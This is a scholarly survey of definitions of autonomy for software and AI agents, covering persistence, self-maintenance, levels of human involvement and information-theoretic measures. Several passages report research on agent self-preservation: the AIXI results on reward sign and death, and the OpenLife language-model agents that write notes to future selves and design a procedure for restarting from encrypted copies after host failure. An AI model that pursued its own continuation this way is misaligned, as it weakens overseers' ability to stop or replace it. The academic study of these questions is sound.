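Franklin and Graesser quoted three Apple authors who defined an agent as a "persistent" software entity with a specific purpose. These authors wrote that persistence distinguishes agents from subroutines, and Franklin and Graesser considered the persistence requirement an important addition.

Franklin and Graesser set no minimum lifespan for an agent. They noted that an artificial-life agent often runs until something eats it, perhaps soon after it starts. An agent also doesn't have to act for its whole existence. Their example was the sea squirt, which swims as a larva and then settles in one place. Sumpy, their file-maintenance agent, sleeps whenever the computer is busy.

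Sumpy's sleep is compatible with continuous operation, but the payroll program's "coma" is not. The best explanation is that Sumpy puts itself to sleep and wakes itself, whereas the payroll program stays inactive until somebody calls it.

A group of scheduling agents is a harder case. The agents can gather to find a time for several people to meet, and as a group they pursue a common goal. Franklin and Graesser denied that the group is itself an agent, because its members disperse afterwards and may never gather again. The group's short life can't be the reason, since a simulated creature still counts as an agent even if it is eaten within seconds. The group is more like the payroll program, because it can't reassemble itself once it has disbanded. Franklin and Graesser conceded that one could treat all the scheduling agents at a site as a single lasting agent, but only by stretching the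 notions of sensing, acting and having an agenda.

Resilience can't be measured by how long an agent runs. A program on a well-protected computer may run for years without encountering a problem, then crash the first time it finds a corrupted file. A payroll program that runs only one day in 30 may recover from power cuts and damaged files. A claim that an agent is resilient therefore has to specify which problems it can withstand, much as Franklin and Graesser defined agency relative to an environment.

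A group can also be more resilient than its members, unlike the scheduling group, whose members outlast it. Abbass and colleagues point out that a swarm may lose some members and still do most of its work. Suppose each of ten robots has a 90 percent chance of surviving a storm, independently of the others. If any seven can finish the job, the swarm has a 98.7 percent chance of success. If the job needs all ten, the chance is only 35 percent. But identical robots may not fail independently, because they share any fault in their design.

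### Devices that act only once

Abbass and colleagues support their requirement with the example of an agent whose first action ends in its demise, which they say "would not demonstrate autonomy". A possible counterexample is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that may circle for hours in search of a radar transmitter before destroying itself in a single dive into it.

The munition acts every time it steers, before its final dive, so it is not a counterexample. A better candidate is a sea mine that lies on the seabed for a year, compares the sound of each passing ship with a stored pattern, and explodes when it finds a match. If the mine turns a sensor or switches on a second one, it has acted before it explodes, because Abbass and colleagues count anything that changes an agent's awareness as a capability. But a mine that only listens takes no action until it explodes.

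The listening mine has survived a year of storms and corrosion, so it meets the resilience requirement even though its first action destroys it. Abbass and colleagues require an agent to withstand what its environment does to it, but their example concerns what the agent does to itself. The mine is therefore a counterexample if a lack of resilience is the only reason for denying it autonomy.

A better reason for denying that the mine is autonomous is that it can never perceive the result of its action and correct its course, so it never uses the gap between awareness and intent to make a second choice. Franklin and Graesser's definition similarly excludes it because the explosion affects nothing that the mine senses later. A mine that fired torpedoes and listened for the results would pass both tests. The claim about the first action is therefore right about the exploding mine, but the reason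 is that the mine lacks feedback, not that it lacks endurance.

| Case | Operates continuously | Withstands hardship |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll program that waits for somebody to call it | No | Yes, if it recovers from faults |
| Group of scheduling agents | No, it disbands when the meeting is set | Yes, if the others can finish when one drops out |
| Program on a well-protected computer | Yes | Unknown until something goes wrong |
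| Agent that destroys itself at once | No | No opportunity to show it |
| Loitering munition | Yes, until it strikes | Yes, if it copes with wind and faults during its search |
| Listening mine | Yes, until it explodes | Yes, for a year |

The munition exposes a problem with the definition of capability. Its final dive is the purpose of the whole flight, but the dive changes nothing that the munition will ever be aware of, so strictly by the definition it doesn't count as using a capability. Defining capability by its expected effect on the world would avoid this result.

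### Agent, autonomy or intelligence

Abbass and colleagues write that an agent can act without being autonomous if it lacks persistence, yet they also call anything that embodies the action trinity "an agent, or autonomy, or intelligence". The most charitable reading is that the trinity already includes some persistence. A capability has to change the agent's awareness, so the agent must survive its action long enough to be aware of something. The remaining gap then drives the next choice. An agent destroyed by its first action does not complete this loop and so does not embody the trinity. On this reading, "agent" in the first statement loosely means anything that acts, while in the second it means something that acts, perceives the result and acts again.

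This reading removes the contradiction but weakens the requirement. A program that completes two rounds of the loop and crashes at the first corrupted file embodies the trinity, but nobody would call it resilient. It would be clearer to use "agent" for whatever embodies the trinity and "autonomous agent" for one that also withstands hardships in its environment. This keeps the distinction Abbass and colleagues began with and discards only one careless sentence.

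### Systems that maintain themselves

Some theoretical biologists hold the stronger view that an autonomous system continually produces and maintains itself, and that its goals come from the need to keep doing so. The standard example is a cell, which rebuilds its own membrane. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis.

In a 1979 book, Varela extended the idea beyond living things. He defined an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on one another for their production and that together make the system a distinguishable unit. The processes do not have to be chemical. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) pointed out in *Autonomy* that no robot of the time was autonomous by this standard, because a robot's existence as a unit did not depend on its own operation.

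Barandiaran and colleagues explained how such a system could have goals that nobody gave it. Each process in the network depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network as a whole can continue only under certain conditions, such as having a supply of food, so what it must do to continue doesn't depend on an observer. A system becomes an agent when it adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain its own processes.

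On this view, not every action has to be necessary for survival. An imbalance can prompt a response long before it becomes dangerous, and the network that maintains itself might be a habit or a social practice instead of a metabolism. This makes the view more plausible for people, whose goals often have little to do with survival, but harder to apply, because almost any routine that tends to reinforce itself might count as having goals.

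In the 2018 definition by Abbass and colleagues, an agent has to last in order to pursue its intent, which may concern anything. Barandiaran and colleagues take a biological view, in which an agent's goals come from its need to last.

Many researchers reply that goals set by a designer are enough. Randall Beer, for example, allowed an autonomous agent to have "internal or external goals", and Franklin and Graesser take the same view. A robot that finds its way round obstacles and recovers from falls chooses its next step in the same way whether it grew its own legs or a factory made them. Froese and colleagues said that these researchers are concerned with behavioural autonomy, meaning stable or flexible interaction with an environment, and the biologists with constitutive autonomy, meaning self-production.

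Froese and colleagues argued that so many machines meet the behavioural conditions that "autonomous" may become meaningless, while the constitutive conditions exclude almost everything except organisms. They proposed treating the two as separate dimensions of autonomy. They thought that by 2007 artificial agents had clearly gained behavioural autonomy since the early 1990s, but that most research did not address the constitutive kind.

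Theorists have disagreed about whether constitutive autonomy comes in degrees. Varela held that a system either produces itself or doesn't. Mark Bickhard thought a system is autonomous to the extent that it contributes to its own persistence. A candle flame contributes a little, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it can do nothing when the wax runs low.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), co-written by a proponent of the biological standard, applied that standard to language models and concluded that they are not autonomous agents. Barandiaran and Almendros found that a language model is not the product of its own activity, is not even directly affected by that activity, does not generate its own goals, and only partly qualifies as the source of its interaction with its environment. They called it an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that talks,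 but still expected it to change how people act.

The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes less strict accounts, on which a machine can be autonomous if it keeps its internal variables within workable limits or has motives of its own. It adds that such mechanisms could make machines more robust whether or not they make them autonomous.

Rafiee and Sutton suggested that self-maintenance in an artificial agent could mean maintaining its battery level, the state of its hardware or its learned competence. Battery level is the easiest of these to program, but it is a poor match for metabolism. A robot with a flat battery works again once somebody recharges it, whereas a bacterium starved for long enough falls apart and cannot be revived with food.

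### Death and self-preservation

An agent can persist without a goal of self-preservation. A thermostat may last twenty years because its maker built it well. An agent that plans ahead may protect itself as a means of completing its task. For example, a program that frees disk space can't free any next month if somebody deletes it today. Once the task is complete, the agent no longer has that reason to protect itself.

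In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) defined death for AIXI and similar agents as the end of an agent's percepts, after which it can take no more actions. They proved that an agent that maximises reward will behave exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero.

Some of the programs that AIXI considers as possible environments stop producing percepts, so its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. Everitt and Hutter, in the volume that Abbass and colleagues edited, give the example of two possible percepts with a probability of 0.4 each. They interpret the missing 0.2 as the agent's probability of dying. No reward follows death, so it adds zero to the total, even though that zero is not written into AIXI's design.

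Adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference to an agent, because it raises the value of every plan equally. But if death stays at zero, the constant counts only while the agent is alive. Let V be a plan's average reward per step, weighted by the discount, and let L be the expected fraction of the future, weighted in the same way, in which the agent is alive. Adding c to every reward changes the plan's value to

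V′ = V + cL.

A positive c therefore favours plans in which the agent lives longer, and a negative c favours plans in which it dies sooner. Suppose an agent looks ten steps ahead. It can either survive all ten steps and earn 0.3 per step, or earn 0.9 in the first step and then die. The table gives the total undiscounted rewards.

| Rewards | Live for ten steps | Die after one step | Better plan |
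|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 0.9 | Live |
| Every reward reduced by 1, death still 0 | 10 × (−0.7) = −7 | −0.1 | Die |
| Every reward reduced by 1, death also reduced to −1 | −7 | −0.1 + 9 × (−1) = −9.1 | Live |

Martin and colleagues proved the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and the agent has some action of positive value, it will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. An agent with non-negative rewards may still risk death for higher rewards. In the example, it would accept a 10 percent chance of immediate death in return for 0.5 per step afterwards, because 0.9 × 5 is 4.5, which is more than 3.

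An agent that acts to reduce a gap, which works as a negative reward, gets a perfect score from its own destruction if it counts only the gaps it will be there to perceive. A disk program of this kind could do no better than delete itself. A program has no such incentive if its goal concerns the disk and it counts the gap it predicts after its own deletion, because the disk would still be 80 percent full. The instruction to reduce the gap is therefore not enough to make an agent last, so Abbass and colleagues have a good reason to state persistence as a separate requirement.

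Martin and colleagues suggested that designers might use the effect for safety, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself until nobody could control it. They acknowledged that such an agent would be dangerous too. Everitt and Hutter added that it would have no incentive to limit the damage it did before destroying itself.

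An agent that doesn't know how dangerous its environment is can't learn this from its own death. Suppose it starts out considering two environments equally likely, a safe one and one with a 10 percent chance of killing it at every step. If it survives ten steps, the probability it gives to the dangerous environment falls to 26 percent, and after fifty steps to about 0.5 percent. This happens even if the environment is dangerous, because the agent can only observe its own survival. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes shrinks towards zero in the same way. If it never goes near a cliff, however, it gains no evidence that jumping is safe. An agent's record of survival is therefore weak evidence of its resilience, unless somebody also counts the similar agents that died.

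*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes treating the missing probability as ignorance about what will happen rather than as death, and explores a rule that evaluates this ignorance pessimistically. If the agent assigns the missing 0.2 to the worst future it can't rule out, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of that future along with all the others, so the preference for death in the second row of the table does not arise. The paper concedes that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. Still, an agent's attitude to its own end can depend heavily on a convention about what zero means.

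### Restarting from saved notes

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, lets it use tools and feeds the results back to it. The model usually keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any earlier information it needs must be in the text it receives. Many such agents stop completely between sessions and start again from saved notes.

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, built six agents of this kind to test the biological view outside a simulation. A timer wakes each agent, which then reads files about who it is and how it should act. It can rewrite those files for its next waking. Each call to the model costs money, and the researchers defined running out of money as death. At first the timer woke the first agent, sami, every five minutes, and sami spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers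 lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its description of itself around a message to "the next self who wakes up".

Whether such an agent operates continuously depends on what counts as part of it. A single call to the model runs once and stops, like the payroll program. The whole system of timer, notes and model wakes itself up, as Sumpy does, and the agents could later change the interval themselves. The system also meets Franklin and Graesser's condition about later sensing, because an agent writes its notes to affect what it reads next time.

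The model, the timer, the notes, and outside things such as accounts and money all last from one waking to the next. The model can't be what makes an agent the same one as yesterday, since thousands of other agents may use it too. If someone swapped the notes of two agents running on the same model, each would take up the other's projects. If someone replaced the model and kept the notes, the new model would probably continue the old projects somewhat differently. So when an agent's goals are in its notes, the notes are the best candidate for what makes it the same agent over time.

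OpenLife offers some support for this. Masumori and colleagues measured how distinct the agents' output was when no one else had prompted it. Distinctness rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level, although the agents sounded alike in conversation. Two of the six agents shared one model and two shared another, but the measure covers all six together, so we can't tell how far those sharing a model grew apart. The researchers also kept changing the system during the period.

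Notes also let an agent retain what it learned from bad experiences. One agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began to record how far they trusted each contact, so that they would still have the warning after a restart. However, a false entry can mislead an agent after every restart until something corrects it.

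For Martin and colleagues, a restart is not death if the agent keeps receiving percepts and its notes preserve enough of its history. Losing the notes is closer to death, even if the same model starts again the next minute. Running out of money was not death in this sense either, because the researchers could and did reverse it. Each agent began with $600, and none earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid each agent $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5, enough to cover eight hours at that rate.

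The agents therefore did not maintain themselves, as Masumori and colleagues state. Their interest in surviving was also not wholly their own. The software's standard instructions had told each agent that it was a personal assistant and should not pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed those instructions and described the agents as artificial life. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply, but the researchers could not separate the effect of the new description from anything that emerged by itself.

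Barandiaran and Almendros object that a model's activity does not affect the model. This objection applies less well to the whole system, which includes notes that change with everything it does. But the notes do not produce the model or the computer it runs on, so the system is still far from producing itself as a cell does. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) concludes more broadly that such systems are not agents in the normal sense, and that treating them as normal agents makes them less useful.

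Notes are also easy to copy, unlike organisms. If somebody started two copies of sami from the same files, both would have an equal claim to be the agent that wrote them, and they would diverge once they received different messages. The OpenLife agents designed a procedure for restarting an agent from an encrypted copy if its host computer fails. The other agents must agree that it is dead before the copy may start elsewhere.

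## Autonomy as independence from people

Most current work on AI agents measures autonomy by how little people are involved in what the agent does. This approach differs most from the two older definitions in how it rates simple programs that run alone and capable agents that somebody supervises closely.

### Levels based on the user's role

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading machines this way to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The framework uses a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, who define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after the role left to the user, and illustrate the levels with an agent that helps research the economic impact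 of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What happens in the research task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks the user which topics to pursue |
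| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for things like passwords and for approval of important choices |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report, while the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The model, its tools and the computer are the same at every level, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice developers can make separately from the agent's capability.

They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background of an application and does many calculations unsupervised. An agent with many tools that deliberately asks its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

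Franklin and Graesser would probably count only the agent with many tools as an autonomous agent, because it sees the results of its actions and uses them to choose the next one. If the calculator agent just receives sums and returns answers, nothing it does affects what it senses later, so it is an ordinary program however long it runs alone. The disagreement is partly about words, since what Feng and colleagues call agency is close to what the older definitions call autonomy.

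The user in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. An agent that has to consult a second AI system before every step therefore has low autonomy, even if no person is watching either of them.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes another five-level scale, on which AI rises from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and then "agent", meaning fully autonomous AI. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this differs from the historical definition of the word and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

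Feng and colleagues proposed testing an agent's level by having it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user until it reaches that rate. This procedure mixes autonomy with capability. Suppose the required rate is 80 percent and an agent succeeds on 85 percent of the tasks alone. If its developer switches to a cheaper model that succeeds on 70 percent alone and 82 percent with a user's approvals, the agent falls to level 4, although its design for involving the user hasn't changed.

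Approval is also a poor measure of how much harm an action can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels, points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

### Scoring an agent from its code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) estimated autonomy without running the agent. They inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework, reading the code that connects language models to tools, users and one another. Three researchers rated each application on five attributes, using three levels for each. The last column of the table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

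| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the lowest, middle and highest level | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the host computer | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Developer fixes how the agents interact | Interaction has no set end | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
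| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was a respectable 0.64, but the researchers agreed least about actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. Assessing human involvement was also complicated. Cihon and colleagues asked whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They thought the answer might depend on the kind of action being approved.

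The first two attributes measure the agent's possible impact, which Feng and colleagues would put under agency. None of the five concerns goals, which Cihon and colleagues left out because goals depend on the model and on how people use the application. They also acknowledged that inspecting code cannot capture feedback loops, in which an agent's actions change its environment over time, although such loops are central to both older definitions. A script that sent random commands to a computer forever, with full access and no logs, would get the highest score on every attribute but fail both older definitions, because it senses nothing and has no intent.

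### How often people step in

Records of real use show how independently agents work in practice, which their code alone does not. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (the time the agent works before it stops or the user interrupts) lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, and after about 46 percent they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

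Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that these measures can move in opposite directions. New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

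Running time is also a doubtful measure. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Users may have trusted the agent with longer jobs, but Anthropic noted that a more capable model can finish the same job sooner. An agent that improved to do 40 minutes' work in five would appear less autonomous by this measure.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examined who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions, using a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 of them. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do the work. In Castelfranchi's terms, Claude Code had a good deal of executive autonomy but much less control over its goals. This division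 of decisions is a better measure of the agent's role than the length of a turn.

All these figures depend on the users as well as the software. A nervous user and a trusting one may get very different numbers from the same agent on the same project.

### Supervision as part of the environment

Franklin and Graesser remark that a person in jail is still autonomous. They were discussing one part of Sumpy, but the remark applies equally well to an agent whose user has to approve each action. The user can prevent the agent from editing a file, much as a locked door prevents a prisoner from leaving a cell, but the agent still selects what to propose, perceives the refusal and can propose something else.

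The comparison fails when the supervisor also makes the choices. An agent has nothing to decide if the user dictates every command, but if the user can only approve or refuse, the agent still has to find something worth approving. The distinction is not sharp, because a user who refuses every edit except one has in effect chosen that edit. It still matters more than the number of approvals, since a user may approve 50 actions that the agent thought of, or specify all 50 in a single instruction.

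### Self-sufficiency, self-direction and interdependence

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argued that "autonomy" has two everyday senses. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine can have one without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail because a mistake would have been so serious. Bradshaw and colleagues called this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine run freely in a situation it can't handle.

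Measures of human involvement mostly capture self-directedness. The older definitions, especially the 2018 requirement that an agent withstand hardship, are closer to self-sufficiency, though not quite the same. Bradshaw and colleagues added that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation. A typical thermostat manages its limited task well in a house but would be useless outdoors in Antarctica.

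If autonomy has two dimensions, a single scale will sometimes fail to rank two machines. A rover that can look after itself but needs permission to move is more self-sufficient than a careless, unsupervised robot, but less free to act. In a 2012 report, which Bradshaw and colleagues quote at length, the US Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy for other reasons. It argued that a mission consists of many functions, some of them running at once, and that the division of work between people and computers can differ for each function and change from moment to moment. The board also considered much of the debate over definitions a "waste of both time and money".

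Its main argument also applies to a coding agent. In one session, the agent may search files without asking (level 5), need approval to delete anything (level 4), and work out the plan with its user (level 2). Feng and colleagues partly avoid the problem by proposing certificates that state only the highest level at which an agent may operate. Such a certificate could be useful to a regulator, but it would not describe how the agent and its user divide any particular job.

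Abbass and colleagues also quote the board's advice, and suggest borrowing a different progression from psychology. In Stephen Covey's popular account of maturity, a person moves from dependence, for example on parents, through independence to interdependence. An interdependent agent, the most mature kind on this view, still works with others, including people, but can work independently if it loses contact with them. Co-dependent agents may also work together, but they lack resilience because harm to one directly affects the other.

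Counting interventions doesn't show whether an agent is interdependent with its user or dependent on them. Suppose two coding agents each consult their users six times an hour, then lose contact with them for an afternoon. One stops at its next question and waits for an answer. The other saves its questions until the connection returns and continues with the parts of the job that don't need an answer. Both had the same intervention count before the connection failed, so telling them apart requires observing how they work without the user.

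However, a good agent should sometimes wait for the user, for example before deleting a customer database. Abbass and colleagues offer their progression only as a possibly useful way to think about machine autonomy, and they give no evidence that people's development is a good guide to designing machines. But the progression fits their requirement of persistence, since losing contact with a collaborator is one of the hardships an agent may have to withstand.

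### A measure without people or goals

Nils Bertschinger and colleagues took a different approach in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008). They measured how much a system's own past contributes to its next state, beyond what the environment contributes. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, gives the measure as

A = H(Vₜ | E) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, E).

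Here Vₜ is the system's state at time t, Vₜ₋₁ is its state one step earlier, E is the environment's recent history, and H is entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. The first term measures how uncertain the state at time t is to someone who knows only the environment's recent history. The second measures the uncertainty that remains when they also know the system's previous state.

Three simple devices show how it works. The first is a thermostat that turns the heating on whenever the last reading was below 21 degrees. The second is a program that flips a fair coin at every step. The third is a lamp that cycles endlessly through four colours, and an observer starts watching it at a random moment.

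| System | Uncertainty given the environment | Uncertainty given its own state too | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin-flipping program | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Lamp with four colours | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The lamp gets the highest score, although it senses nothing and has no goal. The thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as an autonomous agent, gets zero because the temperature completely determines what it does. The formula does not include goals, so a system can score well without having one. For example, Bertschinger and colleagues applied the measure to gliders, patterns that move across the grid of a simple simulation called the Game of Life. The coin-flipping program also scores zero because this measure, unlike Sanchis's definition, does not count randomness towards autonomy.

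Bertschinger noted in a research report for the Max Planck Society that the measure is closely related to memory. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 22, and otherwise leaves it as it was. If the temperature is between those limits half the time, and the heating is then equally likely to be on or off, the thermostat scores half a bit when E includes only the latest reading. If E goes back far enough to show which limit the temperature last crossed, the score falls to zero. Albantakis asks whether a system's memory of its environment should count towards its autonomy at all. Under this formula, whoever chooses how far back E goes decides that.

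A harder problem arises when the system changes its environment, as every agent does. A program might store its entire state in a file and read it back at the next step. If the file counts as part of the environment, the program scores zero, because the file predicts everything the program will do, even though the program wrote it. For a system with full control of its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore leave out E and measure only what the system's successive states have in common.

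Most agents have only partial control, so the observed statistics may not be enough to tell whether the agent or the environment caused a correlation. A researcher who knows how the two interact can use a causal version of the measure, but even that can't determine how much each contributed when they act jointly. Suppose a button toggles a lamp on and off, and somebody presses it at random in half of all minutes. Anyone who knows when the button is pressed can predict the lamp's next state perfectly from its previous one, which gives a score of 1 bit, but without that knowledge the previous state predicts nothing and the score is zero.

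For a language-model agent, the score depends heavily on what the observer counts as part of the system. A model that keeps nothing between calls scores zero when counted on its own. If the system also includes the conversation and any saved notes, much of what it does next depends on its own past.

### One coding agent in three set-ups

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) reports that the coding agents of four major providers share one design. A language model uses tools in a loop until it judges the task complete, and it can hand parts of the work to other agents. Claude Code has this design, but people can use it in very different ways.

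In the first set-up, a programmer pastes in an error message and the model explains it in a single reply, without using tools. In the second, the programmer asks Claude Code to fix a program that is failing its tests, and must approve every action, as the default settings required when Anthropic published its February study. In the third, Claude Code works on a larger repair overnight without approvals, and scripts restart it when it stops.

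| Definition | Condition | Single reply | Supervised session | Unattended run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | In an environment | The conversation | The project's files | The project's files |
| | Senses | Reads the message | Reads files and test results | Reads files and test results |
| | Acts | Only by replying | Edits files, runs commands | Edits files, runs commands |
| | Own agenda, in the weak sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
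| | Over time | No, it replies once and stops | Yes, during each turn | Yes |
| | Acts to affect later sensing | No | Yes, it edits the code and reruns the tests | Yes |
| | Verdict | Not an agent | Autonomous agent | Autonomous agent |
| Abbass and colleagues | Intent | A correct explanation | Passing tests | Passing tests |
| | Awareness | From the message | From files and test results | From files, test results and notes |
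| | Capability | None that changes its awareness | Editing and running commands | Editing and running commands |
| | Gap drives choice | No further choice to make | Yes, a failed test prompts another edit | Yes |
| | Persistence | Not tested | Unclear, since the user may rescue it | Yes, if the scripts count as part of it |
| | Verdict | Not autonomous | Embodies the trinity, resilience unclear | Autonomous, with the scripts |
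| Independence from the user | Level of involvement | Low autonomy: the user does the work | Low autonomy: the user approves every action | High autonomy: the user is asleep |

Going from a single reply to a supervised session changes the agent's classification under both older definitions, because the agent now acts on something and perceives the result, but its independence from people stays low. Going from the supervised session to the unattended run raises that independence from low to high without changing the agent's classification under Franklin and Graesser's definition. Its classification under the 2018 definition changes only because nobody is there to rescue the agent, so the run tests its resilience.

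The single reply is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. A language model writes a reply piece by piece, reading what it has written so far before adding more, so its output affects its later input. If the unfinished reply counts as the model's environment, the model might meet Franklin and Graesser's last condition for a few seconds. It seems more natural to treat the unfinished text as the model's own working memory, in which case nothing outside the model changes until the reply is complete. The same question about where the system ends came up with the payroll program's file of running totals.

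An agent's ability to run unattended depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers kept a coding agent running for tens of hours. The model often reported that it had finished, so a script replied each time with a request to continue. After a few hours, the agent also became less active and often got stuck in idle loops, so the researchers reset it every hour, with a message five minutes beforehand to update its memory files. They expected these measures to become unnecessary as agents improve.

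Franklin and Graesser's typical software agent runs until it decides to stop. The coding agent here repeatedly decided to stop, but a script made it continue. The whole system of model, scripts and files ran for tens of hours, which the model and its ordinary software would not have done alone, so under the 2018 definition the whole system is a better candidate for autonomy than the coding agent inside it.

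Counting interventions can also be misleading. The script sent the agent a message whenever the agent stopped, so the agent would look closely supervised in a message log, although no person needed to be there. The single reply would look completely independent in a count of interruptions and approvals, because there are none while the model is writing, even though the programmer still has to fix the program.
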